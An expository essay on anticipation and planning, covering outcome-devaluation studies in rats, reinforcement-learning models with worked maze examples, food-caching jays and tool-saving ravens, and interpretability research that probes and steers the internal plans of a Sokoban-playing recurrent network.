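A rat can know which food a lever produces but not what that food is now worth. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that after a single pairing of sugar water with illness, rats pressed the lever less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. They called this updating of the food's value *incentive learning*. Rescorla then reported that lever pressing and chain pulling dropped even without a second taste. One difference was that Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to push a panel to get to the reward after pressing, while Rescorla's could reach it directly.

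Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested whether the distance between action and reward matters. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, one on a lever and one on a chain, at first for water and then, in a single session, for sugar water. Eight rats received an injection of lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar water. In the next day's test without reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, rats reduced the first action only if they had tasted the sugar water again.

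Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate effect on the second action to a Pavlovian process, in which the rat responds through a direct association. They attribute the effect on the first action to the worth that the rat has experienced. A drop in the action closest to the food is therefore weaker evidence that the rat uses a prediction than a drop in an earlier action. The devaluation test is still valid even though the rat needs a second taste, because the rat tastes the food without pressing the lever and still has to combine the food's new worth with its knowledge of what the lever produces.

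### From action to habit

Overtrained rats can keep pressing a lever after its food reward has been devalued. In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing with rats that had earned 500. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. Dickinson, reviewing this work in 1985, called such behaviour autonomous because it no longer depends on the current value of its goal.

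Dickinson argued that habits form when a rat does not experience a connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets, rather than from repetition itself. An overtrained rat presses at a steady rate and gets food at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses less. The connection can also be weak early in training if pressing faster earns hardly any more food. For example, if food becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it, a rat that presses 40 times a minute earns little more than one that presses ten times. Dickinson found that brief training with such a weak connection also favours habits.

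Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported a different result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Dickinson's explanation may cover both findings, because rats that switch between two actions for two outcomes, as in Colwill and Rescorla's usual design, repeatedly experience periods when they neither perform one of the actions nor receive its outcome. Overtraining therefore does not always make rats insensitive to devaluation.

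A rat's lever press can thus involve different kinds of anticipation at different times. Early in training, the press depends on a representation of a particular food and counts as state anticipation. After overtraining, it may depend on a stored value, which would make it payoff anticipation, or only on a link from the lever to pressing, which would make it implicit. The devaluation test cannot distinguish a stored value from such a link, because neither represents the food.

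### Stored and computed values

A small maze illustrates the difference between stored and computed values. The left doorway leads to a corridor with a box of pellets at the end, and the right doorway leads to one with a box of sugar water. The animal cannot turn back, so it makes only one choice. The pellets are worth 10 and the sugar water 6. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine-tenths of the same reward now.

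*Model-free learning* stores a value V for each place and corrects it at every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here s is the current place, s′ is the next place, R(s) is the reward at s, and α is the learning rate. The term γV(s′) stands for all the reward still to come. The rule for the T-shaped maze did not have this term because that maze ended after one turn.

With α at one half and all values at 0, the first trip to the left raises the value of the pellet box to 5 and changes no other value. The second trip raises the corridor's value to 2.25, and the third raises the left doorway's to about 1. After many trips, the box is worth 10, the corridor 9 and the left doorway 8.1. The right doorway is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 6 = 4.86, so the animal goes left.

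This rule has trouble explaining latent learning because it moves value back only one place per trip. Tolman and Honzik's rats needed only one rewarded run to show what they had learned about a maze with 14 junctions. Under this rule, the first junction's value would not begin to change until about the fourteenth rewarded run, unless the learner also kept a trace of the route it had just taken.

Suppose the experimenter now pairs the pellets with illness in the animal's home cage until they are worth 0. None of the values in the maze change, so the model-free agent compares 8.1 for the left doorway with 4.86 for the right and goes left. The left doorway's value is still 8.1 after two trips to the spoiled food. It falls to 7.09, 5.57 and 4.05 over the next three trips, so the agent prefers the right doorway only after the fifth. An agent that recognised pellets wherever it met them would start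 with the box already at 0, but it would still make three trips before switching, because the corridor and the doorway would keep their old values.

*Model-based learning* stores how the world changes and what each place is worth, then computes values from these:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, s′) V(s′)

T(s, s′) is the probability that s′ follows s, and the sum runs over every possible next place. When the agent has a choice, it takes the option with the highest value. Before the illness, the calculation gives 8.1 for the left doorway and 4.86 for the right, the same as the stored values. After the illness, R for the pellet box is 0, so the left doorway is worth 0 and the agent goes right on its first trip.

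Model-based learning also fits latent learning easily. In this account, a rat can learn T from ten days of unrewarded running and R from one meal. The drawback of model-based learning is that it needs a lot of computation at every choice.

### The successor representation

In 1993, the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed an intermediate method, the *successor representation*. For each pair of places, the agent stores how often it expects to visit one after starting from the other, counting later visits for less:

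M(s, s′) = expected value of ( n₀ + γ n₁ + γ² n₂ + … )

where nₜ is 1 if the animal is at s′ after t steps from s, and 0 if it is somewhere else. The value of a place is then a weighted sum of rewards:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

or V = MR for all places at once. From the left doorway, M is 1 for the doorway itself, 0.9 for the corridor, 0.81 for the pellet box and 0 for everything on the right. The left doorway is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The agent learns M with a rule like the model-free one, except that its errors concern visits instead of reward.

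When the pellets become worthless, R changes but M does not. The value of the left doorway immediately drops to 0, so the agent goes right on its first trip, as the model-based agent does.

The two agents behave differently when the route changes. Suppose the pellets are worth 10 again, and the experimenter moves the partitions so that the left corridor ends at the sugar water and the right corridor at the pellets. The experimenter then places each agent in each corridor several times, without letting it pass through the doorways. The model-based agent learns the new T, computes 4.86 for the left doorway and 8.1 for the right, and goes right. The successor agent updates its expectations for the corridors but not for the doorways, so it still computes 0.81 × 10 for the left doorway, goes left and finds sugar water.

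With more trips to the left, the value of the left doorway falls to 6.48, then 5.67, and approaches 4.86 without passing below it. The right doorway still has its old value of 4.86, so the agent keeps going left until it happens to try the right doorway.

| Agent | Values after the pellets spoil (left, right) | First choice | Values after the corridors change (left, right) | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
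| Model-free | 8.1, 4.86 | Left (wrong) | 8.1, 4.86 | Left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 0, 4.86 | Right | 8.1, 4.86 | Left (wrong) |
| Model-based | 0, 4.86 | Right | 4.86, 8.1 | Right |

The successor agent predicts future states and uses those predictions to choose, so it has state anticipation. But M is not a runnable model, because it does not contain the steps between the current state and a future one. An entry of 0.81 could mean that the animal is certain to arrive in two steps, or that it has a 90 per cent chance of arriving in one.

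M also depends on how the animal usually behaves, since it counts the visits the animal tends to make. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies this idea to latent learning in simulations of an open grid and a 14-junction maze like Tolman's. A rat would learn a usable M from unrewarded running, but how useful it was would depend on where the rat had wandered.

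Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested people on a task with the same shape as the small maze. Participants learned two chains of three places, with a larger payment at the end of one. They then relearned only the later parts, starting from the middle of each chain. In one condition, the two payments were swapped. In another, the payments stayed the same, but each middle place now led to the other chain's ending. Either change made the other starting place the better choice.

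Participants changed their preference more after a change in payment than after a change in route. A purely model-free learner would have adjusted to neither change, and a purely model-based one would have adjusted equally to both. A mixture of the successor representation and some use of a model fits better than the successor representation alone, because participants also adjusted somewhat to the changed route.

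The evidence on how rats respond to changed routes is mixed. In Tolman and Honzik's detour task, which *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* recreates with simulated rats, three alleys of different lengths led from the start to the food, and the two shorter ones shared a final stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, most rats that ran into the block went back and took the longest alley without first trying the second-shortest. An animal would do this if it had worked out that the block closed both shorter alleys.

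Tolman's better-known shortcut experiment has held up less well. In 1946, he and his colleagues trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered a fan of straight paths. Many rats took one that pointed roughly towards the food. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis by Duvelle and Grieves, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of rats taking shortcuts. Rats may therefore know which places follow which without having a map that gives them directions across ground they have never crossed.

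### Simulated rats

Butz and Hoffmann wanted to know what a learner needs in order to choose as Colwill and Rescorla's rats did. They used ACS2, a program that learns rules made up of a condition, an action and a predicted effect, such as "if there is a lever, pressing it produces pellets". Each rule also has an estimate of future reward and a quality between 0 and 1 that measures how reliable its prediction has been. ACS2 removes irrelevant details from the conditions, so one rule can cover many situations.

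For the 1985 experiment, the program had 204 training trials, 100 devaluation trials and 50 test trials, about as many as the rats. Consuming an outcome earned 1,000 points, and the devalued outcome earned 0. Butz and Hoffmann averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The basic program could not solve the task, because it changed its reward estimates only when it acted. The researchers then tried two additions:

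- With *mental acting*, the program updates some of its reward estimates after each real action by simulating further steps with its rules.
- With *look-ahead action selection*, the program predicts the result of each available action just before it chooses, and adds the best reward estimate for that result.

With either addition, ACS2 preferred the action whose outcome had kept its value. As in the rats, the preference faded during the test, when neither action had any effect. It faded faster with mental acting, which uses only rules with a quality above 0.9. At the program's learning rate of 0.05, three failures in a row bring even a perfect rule below that level. Both additions also reproduced the choices in the experiment with noise and light, but the effect was much stronger with look-ahead.

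Butz and Hoffmann conclude that model-free learners cannot reproduce these results, and neither can model-based learners that do not generalise while they learn. The claim about model-free learners is convincing, because they fail for the same reason that the model-free agent in the small maze keeps going left. The claim about model-based learners depends on how the simulation codes situations. It treats pellets next to a lever and pellets without a lever as different situations, so a model that stores each situation separately cannot carry the devaluation over from one to the other. A model that represented the food separately from its surroundings would not have this problem, though it would have some generalisation built in.

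Another of their simulations shows that a match in behaviour can be misleading. In a 1990 experiment, Rescorla trained rats to earn two outcomes with two actions during a light, a noise or a tone. The noise and the tone each shared one action-outcome pairing with the light. Rescorla then stopped rewarding both actions in the light. When the sounds returned, the rats preferred the action whose pairing was not shared with the light and so had not lost its reward there.

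ACS2 made the same choices without mental acting or look-ahead. It had combined the light and the noise into a single rule that applied whenever there was no tone, so the loss of reward in the light carried over to the noise. The effect disappeared when Butz and Hoffmann simulated the pauses between trials, because the pauses also had no tone and pressing did nothing during them. The rats experienced such pauses, so they probably made these choices in another way.

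### Practice before the choice

Mental acting is a version of Dyna, Sutton's design for offline practice. In the small maze, a Dyna agent has both a model and the model-free agent's stored values. After the illness, the pellet box has a reward of 0 in its model, but the stored value of the left doorway is still 8.1. Overnight, the agent simulates trips through the left doorway and applies the model-free rule to each simulated step.

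Imagined trips change the values by the same arithmetic as real trips, so five of them lower the left doorway's value to 4.05. Three are enough if the agent replays each trip backwards, starting from the box. In the morning, it looks up 4.05 and 4.86 and goes right on its first real trip. An agent that computed both values in front of the doorways would make the same choice. A rat that passes a devaluation test has therefore very likely used some knowledge of what its action leads to, but it may have done so hours before choosing.

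Offline practice could also explain some of the adjustment to changed routes in Momennejad and colleagues' experiment. If people mentally replayed the first part of each route after learning the new endings, they could correct a successor representation without going through the whole route again.

Both additions to ACS2 reproduced the rats' behaviour, so Butz and Hoffmann concede that their results cannot show which mechanism rats use. This is an example of the general limit that Butz and colleagues point out. An experimenter can leave less time for practice by testing the animal as soon as the outcome loses its value. Rats that have just eaten their fill of pellets have less time than rats that develop an aversion over several days. But an imagined trip can be much quicker than a real one, so even a short delay may be long enough for practice.

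## Animals that store food before they need it

Rats in a devaluation test are already hungry when they press a lever for food that comes within seconds. Some animals prepare for hunger that is hours or months away. A squirrel born in spring buries nuts in its first autumn, and a young ground squirrel fattens before its first hibernation. In a Cambridge laboratory, western scrub-jays hid nuts in a room where they had earlier gone without breakfast. Only the jays had experienced the shortage they were preparing for, though their behavior seems much like that of the squirrels.

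### Preparing for a first winter

Riegler (2001), in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, calls hibernation an inborn anticipation, because evolution shaped it and animals prepare for winter even if they have never lived through one. A young hibernator has no memory of winter, so it most likely reacts to present signals, such as shortening days, that also came before winter for its ancestors. That makes its preparation implicit anticipation, like the winter response of cyanobacteria, although a squirrel, unlike a cyanobacterium, will probably live until the winter it prepares for.

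Inborn behaviour can be elaborate and still continue when it no longer serves its purpose. Riegler describes how the greylag goose rolls a stray egg back to its nest with its bill, correcting for any sideways roll. If an experimenter removes the egg halfway, the goose carries on until its bill reaches the nest. Scrub-jays are compulsive in a similar way and will store stones when they have no suitable food. Hiding food is therefore no evidence of foresight, and experimenters have to look at something more specific, such as where a jay hides which food.

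### Two conditions for foresight

Psychologists who compare the minds of different species commonly set two conditions for counting an act as explicit anticipation. The act must serve a need that the animal doesn't feel at the time, and it must be new, meaning neither inborn nor trained. A squirrel that buries nuts on a full stomach appears to meet the first condition, but it fails the second because burying nuts is inborn.

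The condition about needs comes from the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis*, which holds that only humans can act for a need they do not currently have. An ape that fetches a stick to reach a banana would not contradict the hypothesis if it is already hungry. Riegler makes the same distinction between "emotional" anticipation, which is guided by a present drive such as hunger, and "intelligent" anticipation, which does not depend on the animal's current state.

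In *Mental time travel and the evolution of the human mind*, Suddendorf and Corballis (1997) made the fullest case that only humans have foresight. They define mental time travel as reconstructing events from one's own past and constructing possible events in one's future. In their view, it depends on several other abilities, including self-awareness and the ability to separate an imagined state of mind from the present one. An animal that couldn't separate the two could not imagine being hungry while it was full.

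*The evolution of foresight* (2007) argues that memory can only have evolved for what it contributes to future survival, so it compares memory systems by how flexibly each lets an animal prepare. The most flexible is *episodic memory*, the memory of particular events in one's own life, because the same ability can be used to recall past events and to imagine new ones. The paper reviews the animal studies and finds no convincing evidence of this ability outside humans.

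That conclusion depends on the experiments available, so new ones could overturn it. But the two sides are arguing about slightly different things. An animal could meet both behavioural conditions without being self-aware. It would then refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but whether it travels mentally in time would remain open.

### Breakfast for scrub-jays

Caroline Raby, Dean Alexis, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton published the jay experiment in 2007. They kept eight jays in cages with three rooms in a row. Each jay spent two hours shut in one end room on three mornings, and two hours in the other end room on three other mornings. One of these rooms always had food and the other never did. The researchers ground the food to powder so the birds could eat it but not store it.

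On the sixth evening, Raby's team gave the jays whole pine nuts, with sand-filled trays in both end rooms. Yong (2008) reports in *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* that the jays stored three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast. Raby thought the birds might simply have linked that room with hunger, so in a second experiment the team served peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other. The jays tended to store each food in the room that had lacked it.

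The birds had only one chance to store food in each experiment, so they could not have learned where to put it from earlier success. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth judged these the first tests to meet the definition of planning in animals, according to Science News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*.

Shettleworth also suggested a simpler explanation, now called *compensatory caching*, in which jays may tend to store each food where they have encountered it least. Spreading each food widely would protect a bird against thieves that raid only one kind of food, and it does not require the bird to think about the future. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, point out that wild American crows carry walnuts up to two kilometres from the tree before hiding them.

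Other jay experiments tested the condition about needs more directly. In one, the experimenters fed scrub-jays one of two foods until they tired of it, let them store, and then fed them the other food before they recovered their stores. On the first trial the jays stored less of the food they had just eaten. On the second and third they stored more of the food they would want at recovery, although they did not want it when they stored it. But they switched only after one recovery. A jay that found food it wanted might have remembered storing it, and that memory could have strengthened its tendency to store the same food again. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* reports that Suddendorf and Corballis also disputed the result itself, arguing that the birds had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable.

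### Setting the explanations against each other

Compensatory caching and planning make the same prediction for Raby's rooms, so Amodio and colleagues designed a schedule on which they differ. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation over nine mornings, and food was there every other morning. For a bird that found food on the first day, the schedule ran like this:

| Compartment | Mornings spent there | Food on those mornings | Next visit due |
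|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 7 | Yes, no, yes | Day 10, without food |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | No, yes, no | Day 11, with food |
| C | 3, 6, 9 | Yes, no, yes | Day 12, without food |

A jay that compensates should store the most food in B, where it has encountered food least often, while a jay that plans should store food in A, the next compartment where it will go hungry, and perhaps also in C.

None of the six birds that completed the test clearly planned or compensated. The three on this schedule each stored one more item in A than in either of the other compartments (3, 2 and 2; 8, 7 and 7; 9, 8 and 8). Planning predicts this pattern, but a difference of one nut per bird is weak evidence. The three on the opposite schedule tended towards compensation. When Amodio and colleagues compared statistical models of the results, the model in which the compartment made no difference had a probability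 of 0.72, compensation 0.16 and planning 0.002. The results of an earlier version with two foods also favoured a model of this kind.

This result rules out only a very large effect of either kind in these birds. Each bird had a single test, and each morning's visit lasted 15 minutes, compared with two hours in Raby's experiment. A food supply that changes every day is also an odd thing for a jay to track, and Amodio and colleagues wonder whether jays encounter anything like it in the wild.

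A closer repeat of Raby's procedure, with Canada jays, also failed to reproduce the result in 2021. The birds stored food where it was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays had done. Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, suggest that six birds may have been too few. However, a small sample explains a reversed effect less well than a missing one.

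### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

Jays specialize in storing food, so critics could argue that their skill was confined to it. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, chose two tasks for which ravens have no such specialization. Ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

In the tool task, four hand-raised ravens learned that a stone of the right size released food from an apparatus and that other objects did not. The next day they saw the baited apparatus but had no stone. An hour later, an experimenter in a different place offered them a tray with the stone and three useless objects. The ravens saw the apparatus again 15 minutes after choosing. In the bartering task, they learned to exchange a bottle cap for food, then chose from similar trays 15 minutes before the person who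 traded with them returned.

The ravens chose the bottle cap 143 times out of 144 and later exchanged about 78 per cent of the caps they took. They chose and used the stone in about 79 per cent of trials, and one female lowered this figure by inventing a way to open the apparatus without it. With a delay of 17 hours, success was 89 per cent with the stone and 96 per cent with the cap. Kabadayi and Osvath stress the first trials, in which a raven cannot yet have formed a habit. Five ravens had eight first trials, because three birds did both tasks. All eight choices were correct, and in six cases the raven then used the object. Four of the five birds succeeded in their first task, before they had experienced the delay.

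Kabadayi and Osvath then added a small piece of food to the tray, which the raven could eat at once. The ravens chose the stone or the cap over this food in about 73 per cent of trials when they had to wait to use it, and in every trial when the apparatus or the trading partner was available immediately after the choice. The researchers argue that an object with a fixed value of its own would be equally attractive in both cases, so the ravens must have taken the delay into account.

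These experiments address novelty better than the jay studies do, but they provide little evidence about whether ravens anticipate future needs. When the tray held no stone or cap, the ravens took the small piece of food on every trial. They evidently already wanted food when they chose, and the stone and the cap would also get them food.

### What learned values can do

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, asked whether a simulated animal that cannot imagine any future would make the same choices. The model stores two kinds of value. One, v, belongs to doing something when a particular stimulus is present. The other, w, belongs to the stimulus itself. When behaviour B towards stimulus S leads to a new stimulus S′, both change:

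v(S, B) ← v(S, B) + α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B) ]

w(S) ← w(S) + α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

Here u is a stimulus's inborn value, which is high for food and 0 for a bottle cap. The second rule is the model-free rule from the rat's maze without the discount for delay, so a cap that leads to a person who gives food gains value. Animal trainers use the same effect when they reward a rabbit with a click that has often come before food.

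Lind set the learning rate α to 0.2 and the value of the preferred food to 6. The first exchange raises the value of the person from 0 to 1.2. On the second, taking the cap leads to the person, whose value is now 1.2, so the cap's own value rises to 0.24. The value of taking the cap starts at 1 and reaches about 5.98 after 35 training trials, the number the real ravens had. The value of taking a useless object also starts at 1 and falls to about 0.33 after five unrewarded tries.

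The simulated animal chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^v, where v is the option's value. Ignoring the small penalties for acting and the option of doing nothing, it takes the cap on its first test about 99 per cent of the time. The stone had only eight training trials, so taking it has a value of about 3.15, and the animal chooses it about 85 per cent of the time.

The ravens' first trials are therefore weaker evidence of foresight. Eight correct choices in a row among four objects would have a probability of one in 65,536 if the ravens chose at random, but the probability is about one half for Lind's simulated animals. Training had already made the correct objects valuable, so a raven could pick them without any idea of the coming event.

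The model also reproduces the effect of delay. In the delayed trials, a raven took the object from the tray and got nothing, then took it again later and got food. Without the delay, food followed every time the raven took the object, which raises the value of taking it. The ravens also did the no-delay test last, after many rewarded trials.

The result depends on the second kind of value, w. When Lind removed it, the simulated animals could not learn to take an object that brought nothing immediately, and they took the small piece of food instead. The simplest stimulus–response learning therefore fails here, and Kabadayi and Osvath are right to reject it. But Lind's model does not predict any particular event either, because it has payoff anticipation but no runnable model.

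Lind also simulated a 2006 study by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for up to 14 hours. In a control experiment, two new apes got a reward for bringing the tool back but could not use it, and they brought it back on only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that apes that did better when they needed the tool must have been planning to use it. Lind's simulated apes brought the tool back more often than the real apes did in the control, the poorest match between simulation and data in either study. Lind suggests that the long gap between taking the tool and getting the reward made the connection hard to learn.

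The simulated ravens also did worse than the real ones with the stone, and they chose the small piece of food over the cap less often. Lind attributes the first difference to the real ravens' rich experience with people and objects, which the simulation left out. This explanation is reasonable, but the omission makes the comparison loose. Lind claims only that nobody can rule out associative learning in these studies, and this seems correct.

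Lind's simulation shows that learned values are sufficient to produce the ravens' choices, but it can't show that ravens rely on them, because a raven with a model of what comes next would choose the same way. Osvath and Kabadayi, answering critics in 2018, defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures outside one's current senses, in domains for which one has no predisposition. The ravens plan by this definition, but Lind points out that the simulated animals do too, so the definition doesn't distinguish planning from acting on learned value. A devaluation test could, since ravens that still took the stone after the food had lost its appeal would be acting on the stone's stored value.

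### Modelling the jays

Lind left the jays out because the model included neither changing appetites nor an inborn tendency to store. Brea and colleagues, who include Clayton from the original jay team, addressed these omissions by simulating birds that have a separate hunger for each food, a memory of what they stored where and how long ago, and an adjustable preference for storing each food in each place.

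Two rules change the preferences. First, a bird's preference for a storage place falls when it finds a store there empty or spoiled, and rises when it finds the store intact. Second, while a bird is near a possible storage place, its preference for storing there slowly rises for any food it is hungry for. Under the second rule, a bird that sits hungry in the empty room in Raby's first experiment becomes more inclined to store nuts there. The rule also explains the experiment with two foods, because a bird that has filled up on peanuts is still hungry for kibble. Raby's control therefore rules out a general link between a room and hunger, but not a link between a room and hunger for a particular food. The simulated bird stores food where it has been hungry, without expecting to be hungry there again.

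The model accounted for 28 published experiments at least as well as a rival that stored sequences of past events and replayed them to predict what would follow. But Brea and colleagues fitted both models' parameters to each experiment separately, since no single setting captured the variation between experiments, and this makes a good fit by either model less impressive. The comparison does show that the existing jay experiments can't distinguish between the two models. Brea and colleagues propose a new experiment that should be able to.

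Simulated experiments with as many birds as the real studies used reproduced the most important significant results only about half the time. With ten times as many birds, they did so 85 to 90 per cent of the time. Failed replications with six jays are therefore to be expected even if the original effects are real, but such small samples also make the original positive results less certain.

### Memory for events

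Suddendorf and Corballis tie foresight to episodic memory, so evidence of such memory in animals indirectly weakens their case. Scrub-jays that had learned that worms rot over time stored both worms and peanuts. They searched for the worms, their favourite, after 4 hours but much less after 124 hours, by which time the worms would have rotted. They remembered what they had stored, where and how long ago. But Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, notes that such knowledge need not involve remembering the event, since a person can know what was signed in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776 without remembering the signing.

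Zentall prefers to test animals with an unexpected question about something they had no reason to memorise. In one experiment, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just received food and a green one if they had not. In a separate task, they learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. When the red and green lights then appeared unexpectedly after this second task, the pigeons chose correctly on over 66 per cent of trials. They chose correctly on over 80 per cent of trials where the lines had the opposite of their usual result, so they were not just reporting what the lines normally meant. Zentall concludes that several species can pass such tests and that animals show some evidence of planning. However, the pigeons only had to recall what had happened a moment earlier, which is very different from imagining the next morning.

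Modellers are finding simpler ways to build the jays' kind of memory. *Remembering the "when"* (2026) simulates storing three foods at 1,000 sites about 20,000 times, using learning rules that change the connections between nerve cells according to their joint activity. With this kind of memory, a jay can tell how long ago it hid a worm without re-experiencing the event.

The claim that only humans have foresight has become more a matter of degree. In 2022 Suddendorf, Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley published a book on the evolution of foresight, *The Invention of Tomorrow*. According to Undark's review, *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022), animals cannot travel mentally in time, at least not to the degree that humans do. A jay that stores the right breakfast in the right room could be consistent with this claim, whatever makes it choose the room.

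## Game-playing networks that look ahead

Researchers can read and change any number inside an artificial neural network, which they cannot do with a jay's brain, so they can check whether a network that behaves as if it plans contains anything like a plan. Several teams have done this with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Sokoban without a model

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid of floor and walls, one square at a time, and must push every box onto a target square. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. If the corner isn't a target, the level can no longer be solved, though this may not be obvious until much later.

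In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next. Each of its three layers keeps a set of numbers for every square of the grid and updates them mainly from the numbers of nearby squares. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*. It then gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward still to come.

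The network learned only from reward. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a fraction of a point for every step. The method is model-free, like the rule for stored values in the rat's maze. After a billion steps of play, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels, while a system built around forward simulations solved 84 per cent. On levels with seven boxes, the model-free network's success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent.

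Guez and colleagues then made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Its success on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent. The extra time helps because the network keeps its internal state between ticks, so each idle step gives it three more ticks on the same puzzle. A network that only matched each position to a stored response would gain nothing from seeing the position again. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked at levels that a similar network solved only when given six idle steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

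Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour, testing whether the network copes with new levels, learns from little data and performs better with extra time to compute. These are reasonable signs of planning, but Lind's simulated ravens show how far learned responses can go towards imitating planning.

### Reading out future pushes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition of planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Under this definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained a network of the same design and looked inside it for each of these three processes.

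For every square, they asked in which direction the agent would push the next box to leave that square: up, down, left, right or never. The answer depends on what the agent does later, so an observer learns it only at the end of the game. To find out whether the network already held the answer, Bush and colleagues used a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier. It takes the 32 numbers that one layer keeps for the square and gives each possible answer k a score:

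score(k) = w(k) · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers and w(k) is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns from 3,000 recorded games. The probe chooses the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights, it has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes of the same kind given the picture of the board instead of the network's numbers did far worse, so the information must come from the network's own computation.

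Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels. Their probe for boxes predicted over 90 per cent of pushes 50 steps before they happened. The probe for the player's direction was less accurate, with an F1 score of 72 against 86 for the box probe. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and drops with both misses and false alarms.

Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions as arrows on the board at successive moments. The arrows joined into routes between boxes and targets, with several routes growing at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the arrows first traced a short, impassable route and then a longer one that worked. In others, the network changed which box was to go to which target.

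The researchers picked these drawings as examples, but a measurement over 1,000 levels supports them. When the network had to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions improved over the 15 extra ticks, so the plan came closer to what the network later did. The network's ability to benefit from extra time also appeared at about the same point in training as the information that the probes read.

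### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues changed the numbers at chosen squares:

g ← g + w(k)

Adding w(k) makes the network's state at a square look more like the state that goes with answer k. Researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they tried random weights of similar size.

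| Changed plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, learned weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random weights succeeded in almost a third of cases, which shows that any disturbance can divert the network, so the result for boxes in the first layer is the weakest. The other results are strong evidence that the network acts on its plan. In examples that Bush and colleagues decoded after the change, the arrows also followed the long route.

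These levels were simple and handmade. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels, using a more precise way of changing the numbers. The box moved in their chosen direction in 49 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 83 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. The difference arises partly because interventions that would get a box stuck tend to fail. When they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

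The same team also explained why the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses a tenth of a point with every step. The circles usually come early in a level, when one bad push can do the most damage. At the start of a circle, the plan was worse than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 score of 51 against 68. The F1 score then rose faster, by 0.96 points per step against 0.60. Making the network idle for six steps at the start of a level removed about three-quarters of the early circles. Training with reward alone had evidently taught the network to take extra steps when its plan needed more computation.

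### How the network extends a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went from the probes to the network's own weights. Each layer has 32 channels, and a channel holds one number for every square. Of the 96 channels, 59 represent routes. In a "right" channel for boxes, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right. Plans develop in the following way:

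1. Weights that read the picture switch on a few squares beside each box and each target.
2. Other weights extend the route. A high number in the "right" channel raises the number in the next square to the right, which is where the push would put the box. Further weights let the route turn, and others extend it backwards from the target.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights pass these back along the route, which erases the last part of a dead end and lets another route develop.
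4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The third step amounts to backtracking. The researchers tested the importance of the route channels by erasing what those channels had stored from one move to the next. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they erased the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still reduced the share by 41.3 per cent. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40-square level, although it had trained only on the small grid.

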